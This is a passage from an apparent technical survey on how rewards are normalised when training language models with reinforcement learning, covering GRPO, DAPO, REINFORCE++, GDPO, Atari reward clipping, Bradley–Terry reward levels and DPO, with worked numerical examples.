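Liu and colleagues object to the division because it gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, which they call a *question-level difficulty bias*. When they derive the gradient of the average reward, the standard deviation does not appear in it. They accept that standardising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but the statistics usually come from a whole batch, so they do not reweight one question against another.

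The calculation is right, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the difficulty weighting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH dataset with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which drops both the division by the spread of scores and the division by response length. Accuracy was about the same with both methods, but wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. They attribute the shorter answers to the length term, so the experiment provides no separate evidence that the difficulty weighting did any harm.

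Without using the word "bias", Davis and Recht (2025) describe the same facts in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* They show that using any of a broad family of advantages for 0/1 rewards amounts to gradient ascent on the average of an increasing function $h(p)$ of the success rate $p$. Centring alone gives $h(p) = p$, and GRPO gives a function close to the arcsine. Training only on the correct samples, with equal total weight per prompt, gives approximately $\log p$, which weights each prompt by $1/p$, or 20 at a success rate of 5 per cent and about 1 at 95. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds. Increasing the small constant that programmers add to GRPO's denominator to avoid dividing by zero moves $h$ back towards $p$.

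If a policy can solve every prompt, all these functions have the same maximum. They can favour different policies when improving on one prompt means getting worse on another. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on a hard prompt from 5 to 6 per cent and lower it on another prompt from 50 to 48 per cent. The average success rate falls, but the arcsine objective rises because the gain is 0.044 and the loss is 0.040. With groups of 8, however, the gain is about 0.025 and the loss 0.037, so GRPO's expected update would go against this change, which means the objective also depends on the group size.

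Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ over the plain success rate, though they expect the best choice to vary by task. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, offer a reason to divide by the spread of a prompt's rewards. They link this spread to the local curvature of the objective, so dividing by it works like an adaptive step size, with longer steps where the objective is flatter. Under mild conditions, they prove that dividing speeds up convergence. The benefit depends on prompts differing from one another, and in their 7-billion-parameter runs the results of the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

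Other comparisons also find little difference in accuracy:

- *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, compared division by the group's spread, division by a minibatch's spread and no division. Neither test performance nor the growth in response length differed significantly.
- *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) ran a similar comparison and found scaling over the whole batch only marginally better.
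- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Removing both the length and the spread terms gave accuracies of 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, against 52.6 for a single run of standard GRPO. The two runs differ from each other by 1.5 points, so chance could explain the gap.

These are averages over test sets, so two models could score the same while one solves more hard problems and the other more medium ones. The weighting would mainly affect the mix of hard and medium problems solved.

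In one experiment, dividing by the spread greatly improved formatting. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the required format. Over five runs, standard GRPO, which includes the division, produced the right format 76 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 30.2 per cent with the division and 29.3 per cent without it. The arcsine result does not cover this case, because the sum of two rewards takes more than two values and its spread depends on how the rewards combine.

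Whichever function a trainer picks, a larger weight on a prompt makes the policy improve faster there. The weight does not by itself make the model prefer that kind of prompt. The trainer chooses the prompts, so the policy cannot get more reward by favouring hard or easy ones. A preference could arise only if the model had some say in its tasks.

### Discarding the silent groups

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong waste computation because they don't contribute to the update, and they become more common as the policy masters more prompts. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system from ByteDance, addresses this with *dynamic sampling*. The trainer draws more prompts than it needs, discards these groups, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This keeps the number of useful prompts per batch constant, so the update does not become smaller and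 noisier as training goes on.

Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses to each. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Dynamic sampling came last and raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any step. Since the other changes were already in place, the experiment doesn't show what dynamic sampling would add on its own. The extra sampling barely changed total training time, because a few very long responses largely determine how long each batch takes and the model needed fewer steps.

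Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, found that dynamic sampling brought a smaller gain and required more generated responses. With groups of 8 and 300 updates, it generated 2.9 times as many responses as GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 times as many for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.8 to 36.5 per cent for the smaller model and from 44.1 to 45.7 per cent for the larger.

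Discarding silent groups, in which every answer gets the same score, does not change the relative weights of prompts. These groups add zero to the sum, and Okonkwo and colleagues prove that discarding them makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. This assumes that the trainer replaces a silent group with a fresh draw from the whole dataset. If it resamples the same prompt until the answers' scores differ, the prompt's weight is divided by its chance of producing a mixed group. At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, GRPO's weight would rise from 2.47 to 7.3, well above the arcsine value of 4.6, while at $p = 0.5$ it would hardly change.

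In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the "DAPO" version redraws silent groups for the same prompts. It improved fastest on the hardest quarter of prompts, using 3.5 times as many samples. Part of that advantage comes from the extra weight that redrawing puts on hard prompts, which dynamic sampling as Yu and colleagues describe it does not add.

### Is the group's advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that group averages give biased estimates of advantage on hard and easy prompts. A response with reward $r$ has a true centred advantage of $r - p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering the prompt correctly. The trainer estimates this as $r - \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the group's share of correct answers. Over all groups $\hat p$ averages exactly $p$, so the average error is zero, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The bias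 they describe appears only among groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers, which are the ones that produce an update.

The cause is selection. A mixed group must contain at least one success, so on a hard prompt mixed groups overstate the policy's success rate. At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, their average success rate is 14.9 per cent, and a wrong answer in one of them has an average advantage of −0.145, where the true value is −0.05. Wrong answers also occur in silent groups, where their advantage is zero. Across both kinds of group, their average advantage is −0.044, which is seven eighths of the true value. Group centring applies this same constant factor, $(G-1)/G$, at every success rate.

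Yang and colleagues also conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. In this example, a correct answer averages +0.83, again seven eighths of its true value of +0.95. Selection has almost no effect here, because a group with a correct answer to such a hard prompt nearly always contains wrong answers too. Without the division by the spread, the conditional bias therefore does not make training neglect hard prompts on average.

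Yang and colleagues prove that, with the division, the advantage of a correct answer falls short of its large-group value when $p$ is below $1/G$. At $p = 0.05$ that value is 4.4, but no answer in a group of eight can get more than 2.65. This ceiling lowers GRPO's weight on hard prompts in small groups relative to the arcsine objective, though they still count for more than they would under the plain success rate.

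To correct the bias, they keep a running estimate of the policy's overall accuracy. When accuracy on a prompt is below this estimate, their method enlarges the advantages of correct answers and shrinks those of wrong ones. When it is above, the method does the reverse. They added this correction to GRPO and two related methods and trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. For one model trained with GRPO, accuracy on MATH500 rose by 3.4 points on the hardest levels and stayed about the same on the easy and medium levels.

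The gains are consistent, but they are better evidence that extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts can help than that bias in GRPO's advantage estimates was the problem. By the formula for the gap between advantages, the correction also reweights prompts. With the running accuracy at 0.5, the method's scaling constant at 1 and large groups, it multiplies the advantage of a correct answer at $p = 0.05$ by 1.57 and divides that of a wrong answer by the same number. This widens the gap between them by a factor of 1.52, and the gap at $p = 0.95$ widens by the same factor.

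### A looser penalty on extreme prompts

Dividing by the spread also changes how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its reference model. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the division rescales the reward but not the penalty, because GRPO adds the penalty to the loss separately. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the penalty's strength relative to the reward is $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is half of $\beta$ at a success rate of 50 per cent and about a fifth of $\beta$ at 5 per cent.

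Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculates the result for an idealised version of GRPO without clipping. In each round, the trainer finds the best policy given the success rate $p$ of the previous one. The odds of success then become

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right),$$

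where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate. With centred rewards the exponent would be $1/\beta$ on every prompt.

With $\beta = 1$, centred rewards multiply the odds of success by 2.7. This raises one prompt's success rate from 5 to 12.5 per cent and another's from 50 to 73, and further rounds don't change these rates. Dividing by the spread raises the first prompt to 84 per cent in one round. Its rewards are then more spread out, so the penalty has more weight relative to the divided rewards, and the success rate falls, settling at about 31 per cent after several rounds. The second prompt rises to 88 per cent, which narrows the spread and gives the penalty less relative weight, so the success rate keeps rising until it is close to 100. The same $\beta$ therefore allows very different amounts of change depending on a prompt's initial success rate.

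Silent groups have the opposite effect. They have no reward term, but the penalty in the loss still applies to their responses and pulls the policy back towards the reference model. At a success rate of 5 per cent and with groups of 8, about two groups in three are silent. *DAPO* discards silent groups and drops the penalty, either of which would prevent this.

Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with $\beta = 0.1$ and groups of 16. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. The rate climbed quickly to 100 per cent on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those that the reference model never solved. At that $\beta$ the formula multiplies the odds by at least $e^{20}$, which would raise the success rate close to 100 per cent on almost any question with an occasional success. The penalty therefore probably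 did not limit the model's improvement in this run.

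## What changes when rewards are standardised over a whole batch?

Standardising over a batch applies one mean and one standard deviation to every response, whichever prompt it answers. Because the divisor is the same for all prompts, it doesn't change their relative weights. GRPO's divisor varies by prompt and does change them, which produces its arcsine objective. In a large batch, the shared mean is a valid baseline, so on average it doesn't change the direction of training. But it makes individual updates noisier, because a poor answer to an easy prompt can score above the batch mean and a good answer to a hard prompt can score below it.

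### Whitening in PPO

PPO code for language models gives every token its own reward. Each token carries its share of the KL penalty, and the last token also carries the reward model's score. With $m$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of these rewards over a minibatch, the optional reward whitening in early OpenAI code, which restores the mean, turns a reward $r$ into

$$r' = \frac{r-m}{s} + m = \frac{r}{s} + m\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

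A token with a reward of zero therefore gets $m(1 - 1/s)$ instead. Every token in the response gets this extra amount, so it acts as a penalty or bonus for length if the code excludes the padding after the end of the response.

Suppose every summary in a minibatch has 40 tokens and a score of 4.5, and ignore the KL penalty. The mean per-token reward $m$ is then 0.11 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.70, so each token lowers the total reward by about 0.05 and each point of score raises it by 1.42. Ten extra tokens therefore lower the reward by as much as losing a third of a point of score. If the scores were above about 6.4, $s$ would exceed 1 and each token would raise the reward instead.

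Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without reward whitening in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-3.5 judged the results against summaries written by people. With whitening, the models won less often and wrote shorter summaries. At equal length, models trained with and without whitening performed about the same. Win rates generally rose with length, so the shorter summaries probably account for most of the drop in win rate. The penalty on each token may be one reason the summaries became shorter, though the experiment did not test this. The finding is mainly of historical interest, because most current recipes for reasoning give one reward to the whole response.

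PPO then whitens the advantages, this time without adding the mean back. The critic's prediction for each prompt has already been subtracted, so if the critic predicts well, the average advantage is close to zero and subtracting the mean changes little. Dividing by the standard deviation mainly controls the size of the step. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives noisy statistics from small minibatches as one reason why PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

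### One mean for easy and hard prompts

Without a critic, the trainer subtracts the batch mean without first adjusting for each prompt's difficulty. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a hard prompt 0.3 and 0.1, and two answers to an easy prompt 0.9 and 0.7. The batch mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.316.

| Answer | Score | Batch mean, batch spread | Group mean, group spread |
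|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, better | 0.3 | −0.63 | +1 |
| Hard, worse | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1 |
| Easy, better | 0.9 | +1.26 | +1 |
| Easy, worse | 0.7 | +0.63 | −1 |

With batch statistics, the update pushes down the better answer to the hard prompt and pushes up the worse answer to the easy one. This does no harm on average. Suppose each prompt has its own one-parameter policy that picks either answer half the time, and raising the parameter $\theta$ increases the log-probability of the better answer at rate 0.5 and lowers that of the worse one at the same rate. On the hard prompt, drawing the better answer changes $\theta$ by −0.32, which is the wrong direction. Drawing the worse answer changes it by +0.63, because pushing that answer down makes the better one more likely. The average is +0.16. Subtracting the prompt's own mean of 0.2 instead, and still dividing by 0.316, gives +0.16 on every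 draw.

The batch mean thus gives the right average, but with a standard deviation three times as large as that average. If a run samples each prompt only a few times, it may never draw the samples that would correct an error. The noise also differs between easy and hard prompts. The batch mean is a low baseline for an easy prompt, so training raises the probability of most sampled answers, and a high baseline for a hard prompt, so training lowers it. Chung and colleagues' reasoning about committal updates implies that a policy trained this way should settle early on easy prompts and keep exploring on hard ones.

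A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an error on one prompt can spread to others. Suppose half of all answers contain the phrase "let me check", which has no effect on the score. On a hard prompt, six of the eight sampled answers happen to contain it. All eight score below the batch mean, so their advantages are negative and the update makes the phrase rarer, perhaps on easy prompts too. With the group mean, the eight advantages add up to zero, and the phrase becomes rarer only if the answers containing it happened to score worse than the others. Over many batches, these chance effects cancel with either mean. With few samples, more of them remain in the model under the batch mean, although how much this matters in real training is an open question.

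The extreme case is a prompt that the policy never solves. With group statistics, all its answers get an advantage of zero and contribute nothing to the update. With batch statistics, each gets an advantage of −1 if half of all answers in the batch are right. The expected update from the prompt is still zero, so it adds only noise.

### The arguments for batch and prompt statistics

Hu and colleagues make three arguments for using batch statistics in REINFORCE++. One is that GRPO's advantage estimate is biased, because each response's reward affects both the numerator and the group standard deviation it is divided by. This bias shrinks toward zero as more responses are used to compute the standard deviation, and a batch contains far more responses than a group.

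They also argue that GRPO's advantages explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal, because the standard deviation approaches zero, but the advantages can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. The real problem is that two answers with scores of 0.500 and 0.501 get advantages as large as two with scores of 0 and 1, so small errors in a reward model count as much as real differences. Standardising over the batch avoids this, but it allows much larger advantages. If one answer in a batch of 1,024 is wrong and the rest are right, its advantage is −32.

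Their third argument is about overfitting. With group statistics, a response only needs to beat other answers to the same prompt, and Hu and colleagues expect this to generalise badly. They tested this by training on just 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. GRPO reached 95 per cent on these problems but 0 on the 2025 AIME, or 0.4 per cent with 16 attempts. REINFORCE++ reached 71 per cent on the training problems and 2.5 on the new ones, or 40 with 16 attempts. However, few developers train on so few problems, and on the much larger MATH dataset the differences were small and neither method was consistently better. REINFORCE++ scored 21.0 against GRPO's 19.0 on the 2024 AIME and 60.5 against 59.2 on AMC23, but 72 against 73 on MATH500, the test closest to the training data.

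Hu and colleagues used batch statistics to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for general chat, with one response to each of 20,000 prompts. The model scored 46.7 on a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 46.8 for GRPO with four responses per prompt and 44.6 for RLOO. This makes batch statistics a good choice when prompts are plentiful or responses take a lot of compute to generate.

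Subtracting a per-prompt mean reduces the noise shown in the worked example. It also removes any constant that a reward model adds to every answer to one prompt, which a batch mean does not. Hu and colleagues recommend the per-prompt mean when a model uses tools over several turns, because many attempts fail completely and destabilise training. They also found that REINFORCE++ with only batch statistics works best when right and wrong answers score 1 and −1, while the version with a per-prompt mean works equally well with 1 and 0. Standardising turns both scales into identical advantages, so the difference must have another cause. It may come from the KL penalty, which REINFORCE++ includes in the reward. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 doubles the gap between right and wrong, which halves the penalty's relative weight.

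The trainer can also subtract the group mean and then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Subtracting the group mean prevents the pushes in the wrong direction, and using the same divisor for every prompt keeps the prompts' relative weights unchanged. In a test where a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python, this version of REINFORCE++ averaged 24.1 per cent, against 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. It also used a different KL penalty from GRPO's, so the divisor may not explain the whole gain.

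### Comparisons in large runs

Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the parts of reward standardisation separately on Qwen3 base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used batches of 128 prompts with eight responses each, and trained on either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems. When they subtracted the group's mean reward, dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave better accuracy than dividing by the group's. They attribute this to smaller updates, which would make the result depend partly on the learning rate.

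In another test, they kept the standardisation over the batch but removed the division by the standard deviation. This made training more stable and accurate on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones. The model soon answers nearly all the easy problems correctly, so the batch's standard deviation becomes small, and dividing by it gives the few remaining errors very large negative advantages, as in the example with −32.

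The largest comparison is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, whose experiments used more than 400,000 GPU hours in total. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per batch and 16 responses to each. In every run they subtracted the group's mean reward. Depending on the run, they then divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the batch's, or did not divide at all. They found that all three methods performed similarly, then fitted a curve to each run's accuracy on held-out problems to estimate separately the level at which accuracy would stop rising and the compute needed to approach it.

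They chose the batch's standard deviation for their final recipe, then tested each ingredient by changing it back in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours. Going back to the group's standard deviation left the estimated ceiling within 0.02 of the original 0.61, about as much as three repeats of the same run varied. Other choices mattered much more. In earlier experiments, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and training the final recipe with batches of 2,048 responses instead of 768 raised it to about 0.645.

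Hu and colleagues cite both papers as third-party validation of batch statistics. This overstates the support, because Jian Hu co-wrote both REINFORCE++ and *Tricks or Traps?*, and the larger study found a difference too small to separate from chance. The larger study also used the group mean throughout, so it supports the claim that the divisor hardly affects final accuracy but doesn't show whether a batch mean would work as well as a group mean.

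Recipes published in 2025 mostly combine group and batch statistics. *Magistral* subtracts the group mean and then standardises over the minibatch. The recipe by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues also subtracts the group mean, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, calls this *two-step normalization*. According to *GDPO*, DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the group mean and doesn't divide at all. All three recipes still subtract the mean reward for each prompt, but none divides by that prompt's standard deviation.

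### Several rewards in one sum

Developers often want more than a correct answer, such as the right format or a limited length, and the simplest way to train for several goals is to add up their rewards. Standardising the sum within a group then discards its size. Suppose two responses to a prompt can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. If their totals are 0 and 1, group standardisation gives advantages of −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now meets both goals instead of one. (*GDPO* gives ±0.71 in both cases because it divides by $G-1$ when computing the variance.)

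Centring without dividing preserves the difference, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, but it also lets the reward with the widest range dominate. This may explain why the models in *GDPO*'s tool-calling experiment never learned the format without the division. Their correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and their format reward from 0 to 1. Two answers at opposite ends of the correctness scale would get centred advantages of ±3, while two that differed only in format would get ±0.5. With the division, both pairs get ±1. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, also warns that a reward with high variance can dominate the sum, whatever weight the developer intended for the others.

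Standardising can also exaggerate small differences when rewards work against each other. If one response earns 1 and 0 on two rewards and another earns 0 and 0.98, their totals differ by only 0.02, but standardising those totals gives advantages of 1 and −1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as amplified noise, because the two rewards cancel and leave a very small standard deviation to divide by.

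As a remedy, *GDPO* standardises each reward separately within the group, adds up the results, and then standardises the sums over the batch. In the example with correctness and format, reward totals of 0 and 1 give sums of ±1 before the batch step, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±2. The batch step stops the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

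In the tool-calling experiment, the method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and its rate of correct formatting from 76 to 81 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less, with increases of 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting. In mathematics, where one reward was for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 per cent on the AIME with the method and 23.1 with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8 before training, so the method shortened its answers while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. GRPO was slightly ahead on some other combinations of model and test.

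Standardising each reward separately also changes which responses training favours. Take four responses, where only the first earns reward A and only the second and third earn reward B. The first three have equal totals, so GRPO gives each an advantage of +0.58. *GDPO*'s method gives the first +0.73 and the other two +0.42 before the batch step, because A is rarer in this group. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that equal totals generally don't lead to equal advantages under this method, and treats the differences as useful information about trade-offs between the rewards. If the developer wants the highest total, however, the differences are a distortion, because each reward gets extra weight when success on it is rare or nearly certain, just as whole prompts do under GRPO.

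Changing the weights did not reliably control the balance either. Halving the weight on the length reward barely affected how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because staying short was much easier to learn than solving the problem. Giving the length reward only for correct answers provided more control. With this rule and separate standardisation, the model scored 57.7 per cent on the AIME and exceeded the limit on 12 per cent of answers, compared with 53.3 and 29 per cent for GRPO with the same rule.

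### Reward clipping in Atari games

A similar problem arose in deep reinforcement learning more than a decade ago. DeepMind trained its Atari-playing agent, DQN, with the same settings for every game, although some games award single points and others thousands. To make this possible, DeepMind clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, many times as much as a pellet, but after clipping each was worth 1. The agent therefore learned to collect rewards as often as possible, regardless of their size.

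Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced reward clipping with Pop-Art, which standardises the values that the network learns to predict and adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. The agent can then learn from numbers of a manageable size while still choosing actions by their real value. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent trained with Pop-Art actively hunted ghosts and scored higher than the agent trained with clipping, which did not favour ghosts over pellets.

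The true rewards did not always lead to better play. In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly and collect the large reward for reaching the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead, so the Pop-Art agent could not account for the greater risk of its strategy. Across 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32, and the median difference was only 0.4 per cent. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that clipping works as well as it does because collecting lots of rewards of any size is a good strategy in many Atari games.

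Clipping caps each reward separately, whereas group standardisation rescales all the rewards for a prompt together. With two responses the effect is similar, because the better one gets +1 whether it wins by one point or by a thousand. Dividing every reward in training by the same constant would preserve the relative sizes of these margins, but it would not help an agent learning games with very different scores. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learned all 57 games from unclipped rewards. Its median score was 101 per cent of human performance when each game had its own adaptive scale, and close to zero without adaptive scaling.

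## Do rewards learned from human comparisons have an absolute level?

Human comparisons do not give rewards an absolute level. Adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt would leave its fit to the comparison data unchanged. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. In practice, though, the levels that trained networks produce contain some information about quality.

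### The free constant

The loss used to train reward models comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and predicts that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad p_i = e^{r_i}.$$

Now add a constant $c(x)$, which may differ from prompt to prompt, to every reward for prompt $x$. For any two answers to that prompt,

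$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

so every predicted comparison stays the same.

Suppose two poems written for one prompt score 3 and 2, and two programs written for another score 1 and 0. In each pair, the model predicts that 73 per cent of judges prefer the higher-scoring answer. Subtracting 5 from the poems' scores gives −2 and −3, which leaves the predictions unchanged but puts both poems below both programs. More comparisons of poems with poems or programs with programs could not show which set of scores is right. Such comparisons do determine the gap within each pair, because a gap of 1 always corresponds to a 73 per cent preference.

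The arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores causes trouble when a trainer combines several models, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did in *Helping or Herding?* to make it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any one model. If one model gives two answers 2 and 1, another gives them −3 and −5, and the trainer takes the minimum score for each answer, both scores come from the second model, regardless of which model is more reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on $(r(x,y_+) + r(x,y_-))^2$, which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. The models then share a common zero, but their scores still don't measure absolute quality, because the penalty pulls the average towards zero whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

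With enough comparisons between answers to different prompts, rewards would be determined up to a single constant shared by all prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons. The paper also shows that answers to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than answers to the same prompt, which should make them easier to rank. But judges may find it harder to compare a poem with a program than with another poem, even when the difference in quality is large.

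### The levels that networks learn

A network scores all prompts with the same parameters, so training can't set each prompt's constant independently. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested how well the prompt alone predicts the average score of its responses. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models, averaged the scores that a reward model gave them, and fitted a linear model to predict this average from a numerical representation of the prompt. For one reward model trained on comparisons, the linear model explained 46 to 59 per cent of the variance on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses.

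Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which they call speculation. Training sets contain many prompts with only a few responses to each, which may favour a single scale for all prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores on any prompt. A predictable level can still be wrong, since a network that lowered its scores for long prompts would also be predictable. The researchers used their predictions to choose the best language model for each prompt, but this does not test the levels, because each prompt's constant cancels when all the candidates answer the same prompt.

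Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, compared the levels with human ratings by measuring how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a collection of responses that people rated for helpfulness, this share was 34 to 64 per cent for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer collection, it was 45 to 65 per cent for 18 automatic scorers and 26 per cent for people. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raised the human share to between 32 and 55 per cent.

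Some of these offsets have no visible basis in quality. Nearly all the reward models scored answers lower when the prompt was longer, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while people rated answers to short and long prompts about equally. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. Skywork, a widely used reward model, gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

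Reward models trained on comparisons can also learn useful levels, even though the training loss does not constrain them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30 per cent that scored highest under each of six reward models. Human ratings of the kept responses, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt. This left the order within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept responses for all six models. The drop was 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points for the three models trained on comparisons.

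Training on individual ratings improves the levels further. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another to predict each response's rating, using the same pairs for both. The two versions did about equally well at choosing the best of four answers to one prompt. When choosing the best 30 per cent of responses across all prompts, the version trained on ratings selected responses rated 0.18 points higher.

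Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model without any pairs of responses. They used 186,000 responses from real conversations and labelled each on a four-step scale according to how the user reacted. On 948 new responses, the model separated satisfied from dissatisfied users better than models trained on comparisons. This test favoured WildReward because the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test, WildReward chose responses with an average rating of 3.24, about the same as those chosen by the models trained on comparisons.

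### What the offset does to training

Subtracting the mean reward for each prompt removes the arbitrary constant, but subtracting a batch mean leaves it in the advantages as noise. PPO's critic can learn to predict much of this constant from the prompt, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues' linear model did.

Offsets between prompts can add a lot of noise to the batch-centred advantages. If they account for 64 per cent of the variance in scores, they also account for 64 per cent of the variance in the advantages, and only 36 per cent reflects differences between answers to the same prompt. Whitening by the batch's standard deviation does not help, because it divides the offsets and the useful differences by the same number.

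Subtracting the prompt's average made results worse in the selection test because the level helped decide which prompts' answers to keep. In reinforcement learning, the trainer keeps every prompt, and the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. The level doesn't affect the average update, whether it is arbitrary or an accurate measure of quality, so subtracting a per-prompt baseline removes noise without biasing the update.

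GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which cancels any constant added to all of that prompt's rewards but not every difference in how a reward model treats two prompts. Demir and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scores friendly answers higher for one demographic group and plain lists higher for another. The ranking within each prompt then depends on the group, so GRPO trains the policy to answer the two groups differently. To compare the two sets of answers fairly, Demir and colleagues swap the words that refer to race or gender and score both sets under the same prompt, so that any constant affects both equally.

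### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, relies on the same cancellation to train a policy directly on human comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Rearranging the formula for this policy gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

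$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy under training gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right).$$

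Training needs only labelled pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling. The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ takes the place of the reward.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible answers a probability of one half, and 80 per cent of judges prefer the first. The reward gap is then $\log 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the first answer 80 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the first answer $4^{10}$ (about a million) times as often as the second.

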